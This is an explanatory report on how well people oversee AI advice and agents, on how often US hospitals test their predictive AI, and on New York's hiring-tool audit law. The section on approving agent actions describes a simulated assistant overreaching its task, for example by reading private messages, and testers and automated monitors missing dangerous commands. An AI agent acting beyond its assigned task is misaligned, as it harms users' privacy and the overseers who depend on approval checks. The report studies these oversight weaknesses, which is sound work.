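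Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those given error-free advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment, and probably larger on the three cases with errors.

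The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than trusting bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below a baseline. The review also reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently help and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

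Overseers can also reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with the model evidently gained little from its ability, though they may have asked it poor questions rather than dismissed good answers.

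### Recruiters and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both tendencies among professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. In 2023, for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues paid 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task or played a game about trust, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

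One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals in the study followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI advice, they somewhat favoured women. With the discriminatory AI, they adopted its bias and favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but bias by nationality remained. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. They ignored too much of the advice to earn more from it.

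Their pay gave them a reason to do so, because the discriminatory AI in the hiring task predicted performance with 91 per cent accuracy and the fair one with 85 per cent. A real employer creates a similar conflict if it rewards recruiters for quick or profitable hires but also expects them to police fairness. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

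*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger compliance among 528 people in a simulated hiring exercise. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose white and non-white men at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time.

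The tasks probably explain most of the difference. The applicants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study differed in education, income and interview scores, so participants had grounds to disagree with the AI. Wilson and colleagues made their candidates about equally qualified, so no single recommendation was clearly wrong. The discrimination lay in the pattern across many choices, which people can't see from five CVs.

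### Approving what an agent does

AI agents often ask for permission before they delete a file, send a message or run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 per cent were harmless.

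In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to screen each action blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

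The testers had no files of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. But independent evidence also points to weaknesses in user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that these weaknesses contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to their files (some reports involved both). Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

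People did considerably better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task, for example by reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach and took about eight seconds per request.

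Yan's requests described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to notice one technical command in a session of routine ones, which is closer to how rare failures appear at work. Some of the misses in Yan's experiment are also debatable. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want.

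Sending people fewer requests didn't make them more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. But participants mostly chose a rule that made the assistant ask each time, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than a randomised one.

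### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he says, the rules make it seem safe to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame when the algorithms cause harm. He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would review its case before the agency could go ahead.

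The experiments since 2021 mostly support Green's claims about what people can do. Doctors who had been trained and professionals who had been explicitly warned still followed bad advice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

But some review works well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A doctor can compare a note she dictated with what she knows it should say, but she has no such comparison when checking a diagnosis she hasn't worked out for herself.

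It is also unclear how far the more pessimistic results apply at work, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't just copying the chatbot, but the researchers didn't plant any mistakes, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

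Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because someone would have to show that agencies adopt worse algorithms when a rule requires human oversight than when it doesn't. None of these experiments compares agencies in that way, so the claim remains a plausible argument about incentives.

Defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors is only part of an overseer's job. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A rejected applicant can explain a gap in her CV to a recruiter, even one who is no better than the software at spotting errors. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study also thought they were most useful when they could assess a candidate's particular situation.

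The AI Act's defenders can add that it doesn't treat oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on data and accuracy. In principle, that answers Green, but it is less reassuring to an employer that can't tell whether its vendor met those requirements and relies on a recruiter to make up for any shortfall.

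Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, takes a middle position. He would test whether human oversight prevents harm and stop relying on it where it doesn't. Green's proposal includes much the same test. The remaining disagreement is about systems whose overseers haven't been tested, which Green would keep out of government and the AI Act would let deployers use. Green's caution makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as taking someone's children into care. It is less convincing where the alternative to the AI system is an overworked official with their own biases.

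### How many people does review take?

Overseers often have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule, Green told the Financial Times, according to *Green* (Hindi, 2025).

Suppose a hospital group's alarm produces 400 alerts a day and 88 per cent of them are false, the same share as in the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model. If each review takes 4.5 minutes, reviewing them all would take 30 hours a day. The 4.5 minutes is the average time clinicians in a simulation needed to edit an AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*, and checking an alert could take more or less.

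If a reviewer can review for six hours in a shift, the group needs five reviewers on duty every day of the year. If each works 220 days a year, it has to employ 8.3 full-time reviewers. Each day, the five on duty spend 26.4 of their 30 hours on false alarms and find 48 real cases, an average of 37.5 minutes of review per real case.

The result depends almost entirely on the time per review. Primary care doctors in the United States spend about an hour and a half a day on roughly 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. That is an average of 36 seconds per message, while Yan's participants took about eight seconds per request.

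| Time per alert | Hours of review a day | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | 30 | 8.3 |
| 36 seconds | 4 | 1.1 |
| 8 seconds | 0.9 | 0.25 |

A hospital that budgets for one reviewer therefore limits how carefully that person can check each alarm, whatever its policy on meaningful oversight. If it could halve the false alarms without losing any real ones, it would need about 4.6 reviewers at the slower pace. In practice, a stricter threshold usually also misses some patients the alarm should catch.

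Even eight careful reviewers would see only the cases that trigger an alert, and the Michigan model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar problem in the American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 25 if staff also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases.

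### Designs that improve oversight

Second opinions can help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training had ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the ratings of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light raised their scores.

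An automated check can even be the main reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only six of those it let through. The check alone stopped 89 per cent, and together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent. An organisation with a check this good gains almost nothing by also having people approve every command, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

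People may be more useful if they review fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. This shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes in them, because they may reject a plan after changing their minds. Still, a plan is easier to judge than a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that many agents ask users to approve single lines of code, which non-technical users typically can't assess.

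Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. To avoid this, a recruiter could record her own ranking of applicants before opening the AI assistant's. Doing this for every applicant would take most of the time the assistant saves, so an employer might ask for it only on a random sample.

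Wilson and colleagues found a cheaper measure. Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before reading the CVs were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. Nobody knows whether the effect would last through a few months of routine screening.

### Measuring whether overseers catch anything

Deployers can't learn much about how well oversight works by asking their overseers. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under every design, including the one that blocked least. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, and 44 per cent said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the documentation. That shows these GPs are reading the notes, but they can't report the errors they missed.

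A better method is to seed errors, which means putting known mistakes into ordinary work and counting how many the overseer finds. An employer could invent 60 clearly qualified applicants, give them failing scores and mix them in with the real rejections. If the recruiter reinstates 24, her catch rate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Someone has to remove the invented applicants before anybody books an interview. A hospital should run this test in a simulation, where a planted error can't reach a patient.

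The employer must also count the correct decisions that its recruiter overturns. Suppose 50 of the assistant's 1,000 real rejections are wrong. The recruiter reinstates 20 of those 50 applicants, but also 95 of the 950 who were correctly rejected. Only 17 per cent of her 115 reversals are right, so the number of reversals alone would overstate her vigilance.

Seeded errors should be rare, because people who expect a mistake in every tenth file will look harder than usual. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI reviewer similarly checked financial drafts more thoroughly when told that errors were more common. The experiment didn't test people, but a deployer could use the same design to find out why its overseers miss errors. The AI reviewer caught a third of the seeded errors when it looked up one figure per draft, and all of them when it looked up nine. It could recognise the errors,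 but had missed them because it hadn't checked enough figures. An overseer with that problem needs more time rather than more training.

The experiment also includes a simple rule for when a full check is worth the time. Nine lookups at three minutes each take 27 minutes, and the researchers count a missed error as a loss of 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every draft therefore saves time if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts (27 ÷ 600) contain an error. A deployer can use its own figures, though it will struggle to express the harm of an unfair rejection in minutes.

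Seeding reveals only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, the deployer can have an expert redo a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the overseer's decision. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a less demanding version, in which physicians graded 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for omissions, inventions, bias and wrongly included material, and rated how much harm each error could do. To test the doctors' oversight as well as the software, a hospital would grade the notes again after the doctors had signed them, because any serious error still there is one the doctor missed.

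## How many organisations test the AI they use?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report testing at least some of it on their own patients. Fewer test all or most of their models, and the survey behind these findings does not show how good the tests are.

Hospitals are unusually well documented because their trade body, the American Hospital Association (2026), asks them about AI every year. Since 2023 it has asked in its technology survey what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on their own data. These models estimate how likely something is, such as a patient developing sepsis or missing an appointment.

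Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the answers for the federal health-technology office that funds the survey. In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health records. Among those hospitals, the shares that carried out each check were:

| Check | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
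|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | not asked | 79% | not asked | 58% | 18% |

### Why two studies of the same survey disagree

In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published a study of the 2023 answers in the journal Health Affairs, with figures that look much worse. They reported that 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025), the university's announcement, and Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), an interview with Nong, both said that fewer than half of hospitals had checked their models for bias. Comparing the 44 per cent with the 74 per cent reported for 2024 would suggest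 that hospitals improved greatly in a year.

Most of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Chang and colleagues' own figures for 2023 are 63 and 44 per cent if they include only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, almost the same as in the Health Affairs study. Huang, Lyu and colleagues' *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) analysed the survey separately and got 62.6 and 45 per cent on the same basis. Everson, Nong and Richwine's *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), which shares two authors with the Health Affairs study, describes the earlier result as the share of hospitals that evaluated their models "consistently".

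The 44 per cent therefore almost certainly refers to hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias. Another 29 per cent tested some or a few, and the headlines treated them as if they had tested none.

On a like-for-like basis, consistent testing rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias between 2023 and 2024, while the share of hospitals that did any testing hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that hospitals already doing some testing extended it to more of their models. Nong told Tradeoffs that Biden administration transparency rules were encouraging hospitals and vendors to look for bias, which may explain part of the rise.

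Everson and colleagues found that 46.7 per cent of hospitals with predictive models tested most or all of them for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after launch. Another 32.6 per cent did none of these three checks for most of their models. Some hospitals in this second group will have tested a few models, so the share that tested none is lower.

### What a "yes" is worth

Hospitals report these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer. The survey does not cover how many patients a test included, what the hospital compared the model with, or what it did about the result. A hospital that repeated Michigan's 38,000-stay study of Epic's sepsis model would give the same answer as one that reviewed 30 records, or one that found the model was failing and kept using it.

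The wording also lets hospitals in a larger group count an evaluation that used data from "your hospital or health system". One test at a big city hospital could therefore count for every small hospital in the group, even though their patients may be very different.

For accuracy, 82 per cent of hospitals had tested at least some of their models, and about 3 per cent said they had tested none. In the other 15 per cent, the person chosen as most knowledgeable about the hospital's technology didn't know. Even if every hospital that answered "don't know" about bias testing had in fact tested most of its models for bias, the share that had done so would rise only from 57 to 78 per cent.

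Only 51 per cent of hospitals answered in 2024, down from 58 per cent the year before. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that didn't respond were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers can correct for these differences by giving more weight to similar hospitals that did answer, but not for hospitals ignoring the survey because they have nothing to report. On balance, these weaknesses probably make testing look more common than it is.

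### Hospitals in large systems are pulling ahead

Chang and colleagues also break down the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models by type of hospital.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
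| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Uses the leading records vendor, Epic | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another records vendor | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

Belonging to a hospital system makes far more difference than size. Between 2023 and 2024, the gap in testing between system and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points for accuracy and from 16 to 31 for bias. Only about 170 independent hospitals with predictive AI answered in 2024, so their small decline in accuracy testing could be chance, but they clearly didn't share in the improvement. Part of the gap may come from the survey's wording, since an independent hospital can't count a test done elsewhere. But systems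 also have a real advantage, because they can pay for one team of analysts to serve 20 hospitals.

For-profit hospitals appear to be the most diligent, but their figures are odd. They reported the same rate of testing for bias as for accuracy in each year, while every other type of hospital tests for bias less often than for accuracy. This pattern would be expected if a few large chains each gave a single answer for all their hospitals. The chains may have a uniform policy, but the figures are weak evidence that 83 per cent of for-profit hospitals carried out separate tests.

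Epic's customers test more than other vendors' customers. Yet according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the Health Affairs study found local evaluation more common at hospitals that built their own models than at those that used their records vendor's. Both findings can be true because 56 per cent of Epic's customers with predictive AI also built some of their own models in 2024, compared with 38 per cent of other vendors' customers, and staff who can build a model can usually test one. Chang and colleagues didn't adjust their percentages for wealth or system membership, so the figures don't show that buying from Epic makes a hospital more careful.

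The Health Affairs study also found more testing at hospitals with higher operating margins, which is unsurprising given the cost of testing. Poorer hospitals partly avoid the problem by using less AI. In 2024, only 37 per cent of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86 per cent of those in systems. Nong told Tradeoffs that these hospitals have two bad options: using tools they can't validate or missing out on the benefits.

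### Generative AI spread before anyone published test rates

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was the AI scribe, at 73 per cent of hospitals. Small, remote "critical access" hospitals were less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but there was no clear difference for generative AI. Generative AI has therefore spread quickly to these hospitals, which test their predictive models less than others do.

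Richwine and colleagues report only adoption. The questionnaire they used, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), also has questions on whether hospitals evaluate generative AI for accuracy and bias, whether they monitor it afterwards, and whether they have information about how developers built and tested it. Those answers would be more useful than another adoption figure. The 2026 questionnaire repeats these questions and adds AI agents to its list of tools hospitals might use, but has no separate question about whether hospitals test the agents.

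For now, the best clue is how early users of generative AI tested their older, predictive models. Everson and colleagues' figures for 2024 imply that, among hospitals with both kinds of AI, about 47 per cent did all three checks on most of their predictive models and about 23 per cent did none of the checks that consistently. After adjustment for other differences, hospitals that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely than those that did only one to be already using generative AI rather than planning to within a year.

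Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals wanted more evidence first. That seems plausible, though the survey can't show why a hospital waited. Experience with predictive models also only partly transfers, because a doctor's note is harder to assess than a sepsis prediction.

### What companies promise and what they disclose

No obvious equivalent of the hospital survey covers employers or retailers. Research comparing companies' promises about AI with their conduct is mostly about developers, and relies on what those developers publish.

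*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring system and applies it to 16 AI companies. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83.3 per cent. The scores cover only publicly disclosed behaviour, so the average doesn't mean that a typical company broke half its promises. A company that tests carefully and publishes nothing gets the same mark as one that doesn't test, and a customer can't tell them apart either. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

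*Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) found that none of the chatbot companies in its sample explained on their websites how their commitments to responsible AI shaped the way they designed, developed or deployed their chatbots. Google and OpenAI described how they train their models, but neither linked this directly to its principles. The principles may still have had an effect, but without an explanation, outsiders can't use them to check the companies' work.

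These are some of the most closely watched AI companies in the world. It would be surprising if less closely watched companies, such as a supermarket chain that has a page about ethical AI, did better, but these studies can't show whether they do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work in industry and finds both meaningful progress and persistent problems. Most of that research uses methods such as interviews, workshops and surveys, which often explain why people skip a test better than they show how many companies skip it.

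In 2024, 97 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI named at least one person or body accountable for evaluating it, but only 57 per cent tested most of their models for bias.

### Why tools go untested

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons the Health Affairs researchers suggested for why hospitals skip testing: cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires it. The survey didn't include a question about reasons, so these are informed guesses. They also don't fully explain why organisations with a policy, a committee and some money still leave tools untested.

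One problem is that an employer can promise to use AI fairly without making anyone responsible for comparing pass rates each month. In hospitals, the difficulty is more often that several people share the job. Chang and colleagues report that 66 per cent of hospitals had a committee specifically for predictive AI, 60 per cent held department leaders accountable, and 55 per cent held a senior executive accountable. At 38 per cent of hospitals, four or five people or bodies were accountable.

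This could be a sensible division of labour, in which a committee approves the tool, a department supplies the cases and the IT staff watch the results. It could also mean that each assumes another has tested the tool. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two, but the number of "don't know" answers suggests the second happens fairly often.

Nong's earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centres found large differences even among hospitals with plenty of expertise. Their approaches ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool that used AI to a single person who decided what to use. Only four of the 13 described considering equity in these decisions.

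Organisations also rely on assurances from vendors. In 2024, 80 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor, and a hospital might naturally assume that a company with hundreds of hospital customers has tested its product. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Statement of Record for Senate HELP Committee Hearing on AI* argues that the "black box" nature of many systems makes it harder for hospitals to find flaws. A hospital can still count mistakes from its own records without seeing inside the model, as the employer can with its hiring assistant.

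A vendor can also give an accurate assurance about the wrong measure. Nong began studying AI in hospitals because of a 2019 paper by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues about an algorithm used to predict the health needs of more than 100 million people. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost and used this as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients often had less access to care and so cost less, which meant they had to be much sicker than white patients to get the same follow-up. The vendor of such an algorithm could truthfully report that it predicted costs well. A customer would discover the problem only by comparing how ill the selected Black and white patients were.

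Finally, some tools are never listed for testing. Suppose a hospital's chief information officer has a list of ten models, eight of which staff have tested. She can honestly answer that the hospital has tested "most" of its models. But if the billing and scheduling departments have bought another ten that she doesn't know about, the hospital has tested eight out of 20. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024. Part of this rise may be due to different people answering the survey, but a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model is unlikely to have a good record of its tests.

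Some organisations deliberately leave some AI tools out of review. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the AI committee at UW Health, which requires models to be validated on the health system's own data. The committee doesn't oversee models with no clear connection to clinical care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. It may also leave out AI in an approved medical device if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is well established.

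Administrative tools are spreading fastest. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36 to 61 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and for scheduling from 51 to 67 per cent. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals that used models to predict risks to inpatients were more likely to report local evaluation than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong worries more about the administrative tools because quality teams and lawyers already watch clinical care, while there may be nobody watching a tool that sends patients to debt collectors sooner.

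Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, found a scheduling tool that used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict who would miss an appointment, and double-booked those patients. If both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. The tool could have done this even if its predictions were accurate, so an accuracy test alone would not have been enough to catch the problem. The health system kept the idea of predicting missed appointments but, instead of double-booking those patients, offered them flexible times, video visits and help with transport or childcare.

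HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. It covers governance, data management, bias, staff training and the monitoring of safety performance. Certification may clarify what hospitals ought to check and what they mean when they say they have tested their AI, but a hospital with no one to do the testing has little reason to apply.

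## What happened when checks became compulsory?

New York City has required employers to get independent audits of their AI hiring tools since July 2023. In April 2025, the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to put safeguards around their riskiest AI systems or stop using them. Some employers and agencies complied. Many others published nothing or decided that the rules didn't cover their systems, and outsiders usually couldn't tell whether they were right.

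### What a New York bias audit measures

The yearly audit that Local Law 144 requires compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together, but not by age or disability. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 45 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 45, or 0.67. That fails the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers don't have to act on the result under the city's guidance. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

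An employer whose hiring tool gets a bad result under Local Law 144 might still be breaking other laws. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to confirm that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. Rejected applicants could use the figures that Local Law 144 makes employers publish as evidence, so an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to keep it private.

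Many tools give applicants a score instead of a pass or fail. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that audits of these tools report the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, regardless of the employer's own cut-off.

In the earlier example of an employer that raised its cut-off from 60 to 80 points, 95 of the 200 applicants passed at the lower cut-off (50 men and 45 women), so the median score was slightly below 60. An audit based on the median would give women a ratio between 0.82 and 1, depending on how many of the next five highest scorers were women. At the cut-off of 80 that the employer now uses, the ratio is 0.60. The employer could therefore publish an accurate audit showing that the tool passes the four-fifths rule, even though it fails badly at the cut-off in use.

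### The employer decides whether it needs an audit

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the city's test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

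Coverage therefore depends on the employer's procedures as well as on the software. Suppose two employers license the same hiring assistant. One interviews whoever scores highest, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one because it tells its recruiters to give the score the same weight as the covering letter, though applicants would see no difference between the two firms.

The second employer could also be wrong about its own recruiters. People in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment often followed a biased AI that they were free to ignore. An employer might therefore sincerely believe that the score is one factor among several when it determines most decisions.

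An employer can decide that its tool is exempt without getting approval or disclosing the decision. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann complains that companies escape the law by claiming some human involvement in hiring. Some human involvement isn't enough to exempt a tool under the city's test, but nobody will probably tell an employer that it has misread the test.

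### Looking for the audits

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

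Wright and colleagues don't describe the rest as breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may:

- use no automated hiring tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool isn't covered
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it has chosen not to publish
- send its notices by email or post
- have put the documents somewhere the students didn't look.

They call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't confirm that any particular employer doesn't. Based on the search, the share of employers needing an audit that had posted one could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if all the other 253 employers with New York jobs used a covered tool, to 100 per cent, if none of them did.

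The researchers also had Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right, but no one outside these firms has checked. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or shop staff.

Some employers appear to have withheld audits. In interviews for a companion study, several auditing firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool. People in the auditing industry also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet nearly all of the 386 ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues examined were above 0.8. One would expect this if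 employers published good results and hid bad ones, though the published audits alone can't prove that they did.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, including some vendors. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. According to an industry report, over 98 per cent of these companies use applicant-tracking software, but much of that software may do nothing the law covers.

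At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study's result, which looks much better, because each audit contains many ratios. If every ratio had a 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios, particularly for small groups, may be due to chance. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall, which is a good reason to require the combined comparison.

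Missing information is a more serious weakness. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits lacked this information for more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *a* people from a group are known to have applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

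lowest rate = s ÷ (a + x)

highest rate = (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

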